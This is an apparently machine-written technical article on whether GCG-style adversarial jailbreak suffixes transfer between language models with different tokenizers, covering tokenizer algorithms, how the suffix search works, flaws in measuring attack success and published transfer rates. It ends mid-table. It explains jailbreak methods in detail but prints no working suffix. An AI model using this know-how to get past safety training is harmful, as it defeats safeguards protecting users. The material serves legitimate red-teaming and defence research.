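# Transfer of adversarial suffixes and jailbreaks between models with different tokenizers

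## Tokenizers, adversarial suffixes and how transfer is measured

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A computer search finds the string on one model, and the attacker appends it to the request. Since 2023, researchers have reported that such a suffix sometimes also works on models that played no part in the search, which they call transfer. This is puzzling because the search operates on tokens, the pieces into which one model's tokenizer cuts text, and another model may cut the same text in different places. Transfer also matters for defence, because if attacks did not survive a change of tokenizer, an organisation could limit the damage from any single attack by running several models that split text differently.

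### What a tokenizer does

A language model reads and writes numbers, and the tokenizer converts text into those numbers and back. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or byte sequences) from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and passes the model each token's number in that list. A document's token count therefore depends on the tokenizer, while its byte count is the same whichever tokenizer is used (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*).

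Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls the de facto standard. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from data compression to splitting words. BPE starts with single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

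The sample code in Sennrich and colleagues' paper trains BPE on a toy text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The first merge creates "es", because e and s occur side by side nine times and no pair is more frequent. The next four merges create "est", "est" with an end-of-word mark, "lo" and "low". The tokenizer then splits "lowest", which is not in the toy text, into two tokens, "low" and "est". The same algorithm splits "lowest" differently when it is trained on the paper's second toy list, which contains "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". From that list it builds "low" and "er" but not "est", so "lower" takes two tokens and "lowest" takes five: "low", "e", "s", "t" and the end mark.

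Many current tokenizers run BPE on raw bytes instead of characters, as GPT-2 did in 2019. A tokenizer whose vocabulary includes every byte can represent any string, so the target model can always take a suffix from another model as input, though its tokenizer splits the suffix into different tokens.

Two other methods appear in the literature. WordPiece, which Google's BERT model uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it favours pairs that improve a simple statistical model of the text over pairs that are merely common. *How Different Tokenization Algorithms Impact LLMs and Transformer Models* (2025) gives the score as the frequency of the pair divided by the product of the frequencies of its two parts. In the first toy text, i and d occur three times each and always together, which scores 3/(3 × 3), or about 0.33. The pair e and s scores only 9/(17 × 9), about 0.06, because e often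 occurs without s. So WordPiece would join i and d first, where BPE joins e and s. WordPiece also splits new words differently, going from left to right and taking the longest token that fits.

Unigram works in the opposite direction. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, starts with a vocabulary that is much too large and prunes it. Each token has a probability, and the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In every round the method works out how much worse the vocabulary would describe the training text without a given token, and discards the tokens that matter least, though never single characters. A new string then gets whichever split has the highest probability. (SentencePiece, a name that often appears beside these three, is a software package that offers both BPE and Unigram, as the survey *Between words and characters* (2021) points out, so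 the name alone does not tell anyone how a model splits text.)

Even one vocabulary allows many splits of the same string. Kudo shows five for "Hello World", each a different sequence of numbers, and a model handles them as entirely different inputs. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025), which gives this example, calls the split that the tokenizer produces the canonical one. When somebody sends text to a model, the model receives only the canonical split.

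*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten tokenizers with vocabularies of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models share a tokenizer. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, both base their vocabularies on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anthropic, on the other hand, changed its own tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text can now produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*.

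### Safety training, jailbreaks and who can search for a suffix

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever it reads, including dangerous requests. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, which includes safety training. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference optimization, it learns to favour answers that human or automated raters prefer. Many models get both, and afterwards they decline most harmful requests, such as those for working malware.

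A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for instance by framing the request as role-play or translating it into a language that was rare in the model's training text. Adversarial suffixes come from an automated search. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the user's request unchanged and added 20 tokens after it. Their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), replaced these tokens with others until the model became likely to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. A model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on to provide the requested content. They also optimized a single suffix over 25 requests at once, so that it would work on requests outside that set.

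GCG needs gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the model's output, and computing them requires access to the model's weights. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker is in between and might, for example, have the model's weights but not its training data. By these definitions, someone who downloads Llama is a gray-box attacker because Meta has not released the training data, but jailbreak papers generally call any attack that uses the weights white-box.

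Attackers can usually only send text to a commercial model and read its replies, so they rely on transfer. They search for a suffix on a model with public weights, then try it on the commercial one. The results of such tests are hard to interpret. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, concentrated on 13 open models and put their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an appendix, because OpenAI might have patched those models against known suffixes and because outsiders cannot see their filters or system prompts. When a suffix fails on a commercial service, outsiders cannot tell whether the tokenizer, the safety training or a filter stopped it.

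### What counts as a success

The attacker searches for a suffix on one model, the source model, and then tries it on another, the target model. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack yields an answer that a judge rates as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, the rate counts requests rather than attacks. It doesn't specify how many attempts each request gets, and this omission causes much of the disagreement between published rates.

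Some models answer some supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 requests on which models were counted as failing between 31% and 52% of the time with no attack, partly because many of the requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using dating apps. A transfer rate of 40% on that set could therefore occur even if the attack had no effect. To account for this, Meade and colleagues report ΔASR, the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, with negative differences set to zero. Setting them to zero has a small flaw: if it is done before averaging, a suffix that gains six points and another that loses six have an average gain of three points instead of zero. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with the same problem by dropping every request that the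 target already answers without a suffix.

A person or an automated judge then has to decide which answers are harmful. The cheapest method is to check each answer against a list of refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and counts an answer as a jailbreak if it contains none of them, is at least ten characters long and does not begin with a provider's block or error message. This method is free and always gives the same verdict, but it can count a refusal as a jailbreak. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that this happened when a model refused in Chinese, because the list contained only English phrases. The method can also miss a jailbreak when an answer delivers harmful content but includes a refusal phrase.

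Suffixes make this worse because a string of nonsense can confuse the target, and a confused reply is neither compliance nor refusal. When Zou and colleagues joined several suffixes together, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. A keyword judge would count that reply as a refusal if it happened to include an apology, and as a jailbreak otherwise.

Many researchers now use a second language model to judge whether a jailbreak worked. Meade and colleagues replaced keyword matching, which they call brittle, with Llama-Guard, a model that labels answers as harmful or harmless. Angell and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it both complies and gives real help with the harmful task. The score includes real help because a jailbroken model's answer sometimes begins with agreement but contains nothing useful.

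A model judge still makes mistakes, and it may make different ones on different targets. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The ASR it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge is strict on the first model, with a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, and reports a success rate of 46%. It is lenient on the second, with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, and reports 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Transfer studies are vulnerable to this error because they compare success rates between source and target models that may phrase their refusals quite differently, and few papers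 check their judge separately on each model.

### How many tries, and which ones

A model usually draws its tokens at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose a suffix has a 10% chance of working each time. With one answer per request, the expected ASR is 10%. With ten answers per request, counting a success if any of them is harmful, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Angell and colleagues draw ten answers and call the average score the jailbreak's "strength" and the highest score its "success".

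Other papers have mixed the two up. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison in which GCG scored 31% on a Llama 2 model and a rival method that only varied the random sampling settings scored 89%. GCG had one answer per request, while the rival had 392, from which a scoring model selected the best. With that many draws, even a 1% chance per answer becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent the 160 requests mentioned above to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with very random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, their judge classified at least one answer as harmful.

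Trying several suffixes per request inflates success rates in the same way. Meade and colleagues average over three suffixes from separate runs of the search, which estimates what a typical run achieves. Zou and colleagues also report an "ensemble" rate, which counts a request as broken if any of several suffixes works. On Google's PaLM-2, the ensemble rate was 66.0%, compared with 36.1% for the best single suffix. Both numbers are valid, and the ensemble rate is realistic for an attacker who can try all four suffixes. But a question about tokenizers concerns how well one suffix transfers, and the ensemble rate is a poor measure of that.

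Researchers can also choose which attacks to test for transfer. *SEMA* (2026), which studies multi-turn jailbreaks, calculates its transfer rate only over prompts that already succeeded on the source model, so prompts that failed there are left out of the denominator. This fits an attacker who tests prompts locally on an open model and sends only the successful ones to the target.

An invented example shows how much results from the same data can differ under these rules. It uses 100 harmful requests and three suffixes from one source model, with one answer per combination and a judge that makes no errors. The target answers 10 requests without a suffix, and 18, 14 and 16 with the first, second and third suffixes. On the target, at least one suffix works for 30 requests. On the source model, at least one works for 40, including 28 of those 30.

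| Counting rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average ΔASR | (18 + 14 + 16)/3 − 10 | 6 points |
| Average ASR | (18 + 14 + 16)/3 | 16% |
| Any of the three suffixes | 30/100 | 30% |
| Any suffix, only requests that fell on the source | 28/40 | 70% |

One paper could use these data to report that suffixes barely transfer, while another could report that 70% of successful attacks transfer. Sampling ten answers per request or using a lenient judge would raise the 70% figure further.

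### Why a change of tokens should matter

Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their suffixes worked even on models that use "completely different tokens" for the same text. The method gives no reason to expect this. GCG tries tokens from the source model's vocabulary and keeps a swap because that token, in that position, made the source model more likely to agree. Another model's vocabulary may not contain the token. Its tokenizer may split the same letters into three pieces or merge them with neighboring letters, just as one toy tokenizer split "lowest" into two tokens and the other split it into five. GCG also needs a shared vocabulary to optimize one suffix on several models, because it adds up their gradients token by token. For that reason, Meade and colleagues could not combine Llama 2 with Google's Gemma in one search.

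If an adversarial suffix worked only because of its exact tokens, it should fail on a model whose tokenizer splits the text differently. When a suffix does transfer, either enough of its tokens must stay the same under the new tokenizer, or the target model must be responding to something in the text that does not depend on how it is split.

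## How a suffix found on one vocabulary is read by another

The search produces a suffix as a list of the source model's tokens. The suffix is converted to text, which the target model's tokenizer splits into a different list of tokens. How much this weakens the attack depends on how closely the search fitted the suffix to the source model's tokens.

### How GCG chooses tokens

GCG starts with a harmful request followed by a placeholder suffix and changes the suffix one token at a time. To compare two versions of the suffix it needs a single number, the loss. Zou and colleagues wrote an opening phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. They defined the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with exactly that phrase:

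L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the phrase. The probability is a product with one factor per token. If the model gives a three-token phrase the probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.072 and the loss is about 2.63. A lower loss means the model is more likely to open with the phrase.

The phrase restates the request to tie the model's agreement to it. If the loss covered only a first word of agreement, a suffix could score well with an instruction to drop the request and do something harmless, since the model would agree to that too. Zou and colleagues also decided against a loss that requires one complete harmful answer. Most requests have many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would be of little use for other requests.

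The surest way to lower the loss would be to try every possible one-token swap. For a 20-token suffix and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single step would take about 640,000 runs of the model. GCG therefore uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try.

The model uses each token's number to look up a vector called the token's embedding. This lookup can also be written as a multiplication of the model's embedding table by a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The loss is then a function of the entries in the list, and one backward pass through the model gives its derivative with respect to each of them. This gives GCG a gradient for every position in the suffix, with one entry per token in the vocabulary. A strongly negative entry suggests that putting the corresponding token in that position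 would lower the loss.

In an invented example, vocabulary A has only four tokens: "reset", "now", "res" and "the". One position in the suffix holds "the", and the loss is 2.63. The estimated loss after a swap is the current loss plus the new token's gradient entry minus the current token's entry.

| Token | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset | −0.8 | 1.63 | 2.40 |
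| res | −0.5 | 1.93 | 2.10 |
| now | 0.1 | 2.53 | not tested |
| the (current) | 0.2 | 2.63 | 2.63 |

The gradient ranks "reset" first, but it describes the effect of a very small change, while a swap replaces a whole token. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. If the shortlist has two tokens, "reset" and "res", GCG runs the model on each and keeps "res" because it gives the lower loss. The probability of the opening phrase rises from 0.072 to about 0.12.

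GCG draws up a shortlist for every position, takes a random sample of single swaps from all the shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. Then it computes new gradients and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, is nearly identical but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 produce exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded for 57% of them and AutoPrompt for 3%.

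### Where the vocabulary enters

To find one suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients from all the requests and used the sum to shortlist candidate tokens. They also summed gradients across models, which requires the models to share a tokenizer. Their source models, Vicuna and Guanaco, share one because both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA.

A second toy vocabulary, B, contains "res", "et", "now" and "the". Its gradient also has four entries, so a computer could add it to A's, but the result would be meaningless because the first entry stands for "reset" in A and "res" in B. Reordering the entries would line up the three shared tokens but would not help with "reset", since B has no embedding for that token and so no derivative with respect to it. A suffix may also occupy two positions under A and three under B, in which case there is no single "second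 position" whose gradients could be summed.

Losses are easier to combine than gradients, since each model produces one number for a given text however it splits that text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao et al., 2025) used this in a search for garbled strings with harmless content. The search generated token swaps separately from the gradients of two models with different tokenizers, converted all the candidates into text, scored every text on both models and kept the best. Separate vocabularies therefore make it less efficient to search across several models, but they don't prevent it.

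### From tokens to text and back

The search produces a list of token IDs, but a hosted model accepts only text, so the attacker has to decode the suffix first. The service inserts that text into a template with a system prompt and turn markers, then tokenizes the result. The resulting suffix tokens may differ from the ones the search found, even if the target is the source model.

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives a harmless example from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary includes "The", "T" and "he" as separate tokens. GCG can choose any token for any position, so it may put "T" directly before "he". Decoding gives "The", which the tokenizer then encodes as a single token. The suffix is now one token shorter, and GCG has measured the loss on a token sequence that the model will never receive from text.

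Text that models write themselves rarely changes tokens when it is decoded and re-encoded. Dong and Qin tested the output of four models and found that at most 0.08% of the tokens changed, although up to 5.2% of the outputs contained at least one change. Models learn from canonical splits (the ones their tokenizers produce) and mostly reproduce them. Nothing in GCG's loss or gradient favours canonical splits, so attack software must check for them separately, usually by decoding the suffix, encoding it again, and discarding it if the tokens differ.

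Earlier packages for testing attacks checked whether a suffix keeps the same tokens when it is converted to text and tokenized again, but they ran this check on the suffix alone. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer et al., 2025), a paper about a newer package, describes the gap this leaves. In a conversation, the suffix's first letters can merge with the end of the request, or its last letters with the template that follows, so a suffix that passes the check can still change. Beyer and colleagues tokenized the whole conversation at once and compared the two methods on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate inputs. Their filter caught 2% more token sequences that cannot be produced from text, and these appeared in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were unreachable in this way.

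The stricter filter, together with corrections to spaces and end-of-turn markers, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. This figure does not isolate the filter's effect, but it suggests that some published failures of GCG came from faulty token handling. A transfer study with the same fault would underestimate transfer for reasons unrelated to the target's tokenizer.

### The same text under another tokenizer

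On a different model, changed tokens are the normal case. Suppose a search on model A has found the suffix "resetnow", made of the tokens "reset" and "now". Model B has no token "reset", so its tokenizer splits the text into "res", "et" and "now". (Real vocabularies also contain single bytes or characters. Without them, each of these strings has only one possible split under each vocabulary.)

Two measures describe the difference, and Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, define both with a direction. Vocabulary overlap from A to B is the share of A's vocabulary that also exists in B's. A and B have three tokens in common out of four each, so the overlap is 3/4 in both directions. Token consistency concerns one particular string. If T_A and T_B are its tokens under the two tokenizers, the consistency from A to B is

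|T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_A|

For "resetnow", only "now" appears in both splits. That is one of A's two tokens and one of B's three, so the consistency is 1/2 from A to B and 1/3 from B to A. Other strings give very different values with the same two vocabularies:

| Text | Split under A | Split under B | Consistency, A to B | Consistency, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thenow | the + now | the + now | 1 | 1 |
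| resetnow | reset + now | res + et + now | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| reset | reset | res + et | 0 | 0 |

The overlap is 3/4 in every row, but the consistency ranges from 0 to 1, so the overlap between two vocabularies does not determine how much of a given suffix will survive. For example, the token "res" is in both vocabularies and counts towards the overlap, but A's tokenizer does not use it for "reset" because A has a token for the whole word.

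Token consistency also ignores position and spelling. It counts "now" as a shared token although "now" is the second token under A and the third under B, and it gives no credit for "res" and "et" together spelling "reset", the token they replace. Nor does it measure whether the target treats the two pieces as equivalent to "reset", which depends on what the target learned in training.

### The case for failure

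In the toy example, the search on model A chose "reset" as a single token, but model B's tokenizer splits it into two. The extra token also moves everything after it one position later, including the template that marks the start of the answer. A suffix that depends on a precise arrangement of tokens would lose that arrangement on model B.

Some evidence suggests that suffixes become specific to their source models. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, transfer to models outside the search improved during the first half of the search and declined in the second, while the loss on the source models levelled off. They saw this as possible overfitting. But a suffix can overfit to the source model's weights as well as to its tokens, and the run does not separate the two.

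Changing how a text is split into tokens affects a model even when everything else stays the same. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave one model, OLMo 2, the same programming problems in many different splits and measured how far each new split moved the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The shifts shrank a great deal during pretraining but never disappeared, and in the last layer the average shift grew. Even when the model always chose its most likely next token, so that chance played no part, it wrote different programs for different splits of the same problem, and it solved some problems only when they were split in an unusual way. A suffix that only just tips a model from refusing to agreeing might stop working after such a shift.

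Each model learns its own embeddings, so even a token that both vocabularies contain, such as "now", has unrelated vectors in two models that different developers trained from scratch. GCG's gradient passed through A's vectors, which B does not use.

Different embeddings alone do not prevent a suffix from transferring. The embeddings of ordinary words also differ between models, yet an ordinary question works on all of them because each model has learned what the words mean. Different embeddings would stop a suffix only if it relied on accidental features of model A's vectors and not on anything both models learned from text. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to changed tokens and positions, since models can handle a word that appears later in a sentence or in an unfamiliar spelling as long as they can recognise it.

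### The case for survival

Another model's tokenizer may split much of a suffix into the same tokens. BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so vocabularies trained on similar text tend to share short common words, common word parts and punctuation. Most tokenizers also split text at spaces before they merge anything, so a change in how one word is tokenized cannot spread to the next. In tests on real models, Nurlanov and colleagues found that vocabularies overlapped by 49% on average, but 81% to 84% of suffix tokens stayed the same under another model's tokenizer.

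Nurlanov and colleagues started their search from random tokens, but the resulting suffixes contained recognisable fragments, such as pieces of instructions, role-play and formatting commands. A readable fragment keeps its meaning however a tokenizer splits it, provided the target model can put the pieces together.

Models are good at reading text that has been split into tokens in an unusual way. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, replacing the canonical split of the input with a random, finer one. The models did somewhat worse when every letter was a separate token, but remained usable.

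| Model | Performance kept, random split | Performance kept, one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Such splits did not appear in any of these models' pretraining data. Zheng and colleagues found that the models learned to handle them during supervised fine-tuning. Models with only pretraining captured the rough meaning of the oddly split text, but they processed it as misspelled and produced misspelled nonsense. Fine-tuned models replied in normal language because the style of the instruction no longer determined the style of the answer.

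Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that when a word arrives letter by letter, the model's internal activations come to represent the whole-word token that the tokenizer would normally have produced. The model combines information from the letters through attention, which lets one position draw on others. When the researchers blocked attention between those letters in the early layers, both this reconstruction and the model's performance dropped sharply. In the toy example, a model that can rebuild words this way could treat "res" and "et" much as it would treat a single "reset" token if its vocabulary had one.

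These experiments only approximate transfer, because they keep one model and feed it splits that its tokenizer would not produce. In transfer, the target's own tokenizer splits the suffix into its canonical form, which the target handles best, so transfer should be easier than the experiments imply. But the experiments use benchmark questions in clear language, whereas suffixes mix word fragments, symbols and sometimes several languages.

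*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many tokens. Within English, models were also more likely to answer incorrectly after a new split when a question had more tokens per word. Gibberish also takes many tokens for its length, so the high figures for English benchmarks probably overstate how well a model can read a suffix that has been split differently. Robustness to new splits also carries a risk, because an attacker who controls the split can use it to get past safety training, as Ghosh and Jyothi note from earlier work.

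Duan and colleagues studied garbled strings that are closer to real suffixes. They took short passages about invented things, so that no model could know the answers from training, and searched for unreadable versions from which two source models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, could reconstruct the original. Then they asked other models plain questions about the garbled passages. A second set used simple arithmetic word problems. The baseline was the original text with its words shuffled and special characters inserted, which was also the starting point for the search.

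The five models that had no part in the search, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, correctly answered an average of 80% of the questions about garbled passages, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for the shuffled version. On the arithmetic problems, they averaged 54% with garbled text, 88% with the original and 27% with the shuffled version. So the search had added something beyond the keywords that survive shuffling, and models with other tokenizers could use it. The gain varied by model. On the passages, the smaller Llama 3 model rose from 29% with shuffled text to 63% with garbled text, and GPT-4o rose from 61% to 88%.

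Duan and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to ignore irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. Their result shows that machine-made gibberish can convey meaning to models with different tokenizers. They did not test whether it can stop a model from refusing, as a jailbreak suffix must, which is harder than conveying facts to a model that is willing to answer. Their search also scored every candidate on two tokenizers, which favours strings that do not depend on either one. A suffix found on a single model has not been selected in this way.

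### Attacks on text and attacks on internal activations

The two arguments differ on whether a suffix exploits a pattern in the source model's internal vectors or something in the text that many models respond to. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied this distinction directly in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They proposed that attacks on a model's input, such as text or the pixels given to an image classifier, can transfer, but that attacks on its internal activations do not unless the source and target models arrange their activations in nearly the same way.

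They began with a proof for a simple case. A network turns an input x into a vector of activations φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network uses the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Both networks therefore give the same output for every input, although their activations differ. If an attacker changes x, the output changes by the same amount in both networks, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the activations, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · Qδ in the second. For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, the attack changes the first network's output by 1 and does not change the second's.

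With many dimensions, a random rotation almost always removes most of an attack's effect. Gupta and colleagues consider the strongest attack of a given size on the first network. They show that the ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first averages zero and has a variance of 1/H, where H is the number of dimensions. Half the time, the attack pushes the second network in the wrong direction. For H = 4,096, a common size for models with seven or eight billion parameters, their formula gives a typical effect of about 1.2% of the original, and the chance of keeping even a tenth of it is below three in a billion.

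Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they tested the idea on three kinds of models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels transferred to the other classifiers with little or no loss of effectiveness. Attacks on inner layers mostly failed to transfer, although some on the first layer succeeded.

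For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are vectors fed directly into the model in place of token embeddings. They optimized 80 such vectors on one model and inserted them into another with embeddings of the same length. They attacked eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five times each, and had GPT-4.1 mini rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. The soft prompts hardly ever worked on another model. But they were also unreliable on the models they were made for, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions. The comparison with text attacks is also limited because it uses Zou and colleagues' older results instead of new GCG runs on the same eight models.

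They then tested whether similar activations would restore transfer. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at intervals, which gave 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, often with the same success as on the source model. The activations of any two versions, compared on the same 100 texts, had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For models that different developers trained independently, the average was below 0.05.

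A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gave less clear results. It was above 0.99 for the related versions, but between about 0.4 and 0.99 for independent models. CKA compares how a set of inputs lies relative to one another and ignores rotations of the whole arrangement, but a rotation is what defeats the attack in the proof. Two models can therefore have nearly the same arrangement of texts and still not share soft prompts.

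In the test closest to GCG, Gupta and colleagues used 16 models that combine an image encoder with a language model, but gave them no images. They searched for a suffix on two models at a time and tried it on the other 14. Text suffixes transferred with success rates of up to 100% on models outside the search, but a single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

If x in the proof is the text, the tokenizer is just the first step in computing φ(x), so two models that respond alike to every text are vulnerable to the same suffixes, even if they split the text into different tokens. A soft prompt can't be transferred as text, because its vectors generally match no token and no text can produce them. Similarly, a token sequence that does not survive decoding may work when a researcher feeds the token numbers directly into the source model, but no text can carry it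 to a target.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that two models respond alike, though. Developers train their models on similar text and with similar goals, so the models respond alike to most ordinary requests. Experiments are needed to find out whether they also respond alike to a string of fragments that hardly occurs in any training text. In the test with 16 models, suffixes appeared to transfer better between models built on the same language model. Such models share a tokenizer, but they also share most of their training, so either could explain the result.

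## Transfer rates between open models

When both models are open, researchers know how each one splits text, and no hidden filter or system prompt affects the result. LLaMA and Llama 2 use the same tokenizer, and so do Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, which are fine-tuned from them. Llama 3, Gemma, DeepSeek, Mistral, Yi and MPT all split text differently from Llama 2 and from one another. Researchers can therefore compare transfer between models that share a tokenizer with transfer between models that don't.

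The open models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, even in the papers from 2026, and most have 7 to 13 billion parameters. The success rates describe older models, but they are still evidence of how much the tokenizer affects transfer.

### Thirteen open models in 2024

Meade and colleagues began with three sets of source models from Zou and colleagues' work, which were Vicuna 7B alone, Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B, and both Vicuna models with Guanaco 7B and 13B. All of them use the LLaMA tokenizer. For each set, they ran GCG three times and tried the three resulting suffixes on 13 models. They tested with the same 25 harmful requests they had used in the search, which favours the attack.

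Suffixes from two of the sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, whose tokenizer differs from Vicuna's. Suffixes from the two Vicuna-only sets worked on Guanaco 7B, which shares Vicuna's tokenizer. The average ΔASR was zero on Llama 2 7B, which also shares it, and on Gemma 7B and one of the two Starling models, which do not. Transfer therefore succeeded in some cases and failed in others, both with and without a shared tokenizer.

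Safety training was a better predictor of which targets resisted the suffixes. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, which resisted them, had been trained with preference optimization, while the more susceptible MPT and Guanaco had not. One exception was OpenChat 3.5, which resisted the suffixes even though Meade and colleagues do not count it as preference-trained.

Meade and colleagues then searched for suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, using six models individually and three pairs. Each pair came from one family, because a joint search needs a shared vocabulary and neither Gemma nor Starling shares one with Llama 2. None of these searches produced a suffix that worked on a Llama 2 model outside the search. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although the two models share a tokenizer.

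The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence about transfer, however, because the suffixes barely worked on 13B itself. The three suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, or one request in 25. Two of them did not work for any request, so the third must have worked for three requests.

Another of their comparisons holds both the tokenizer and the pretrained weights fixed. They took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and fine-tuned it on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 examples about safety. The resulting model, Saferpaca 7B, seemed safe when not under attack, giving harmful answers to an average of 2.1% of the requests in five benchmarks. Suffixes from other models transferred well to Saferpaca but hardly at all to Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B. These results use the best of 21 source sets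 for each target, so they overstate what a typical suffix achieves, but the same selection applies to both models. Since the two models share a tokenizer and pretrained weights, the difference must come from their later training.

Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models; they do not rule out that such suffixes exist. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

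### One target, several source tokenizers

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five chat models of about seven billion parameters and tried the resulting strings on all five. Only Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer. They tested 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4 as the judge. They tried each string after the request, where the search had optimized it, and also before the request, and counted a request as broken if either placement worked. Subtracting the gain they report from adding the second placement gives the rate for the suffix position alone. The table lists this suffix-only rate first, then the rate for either position, both in percent.

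| Source | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 39 | 0 / 0 | 25 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 / 27 | 45 / 46 | 34 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 52 |
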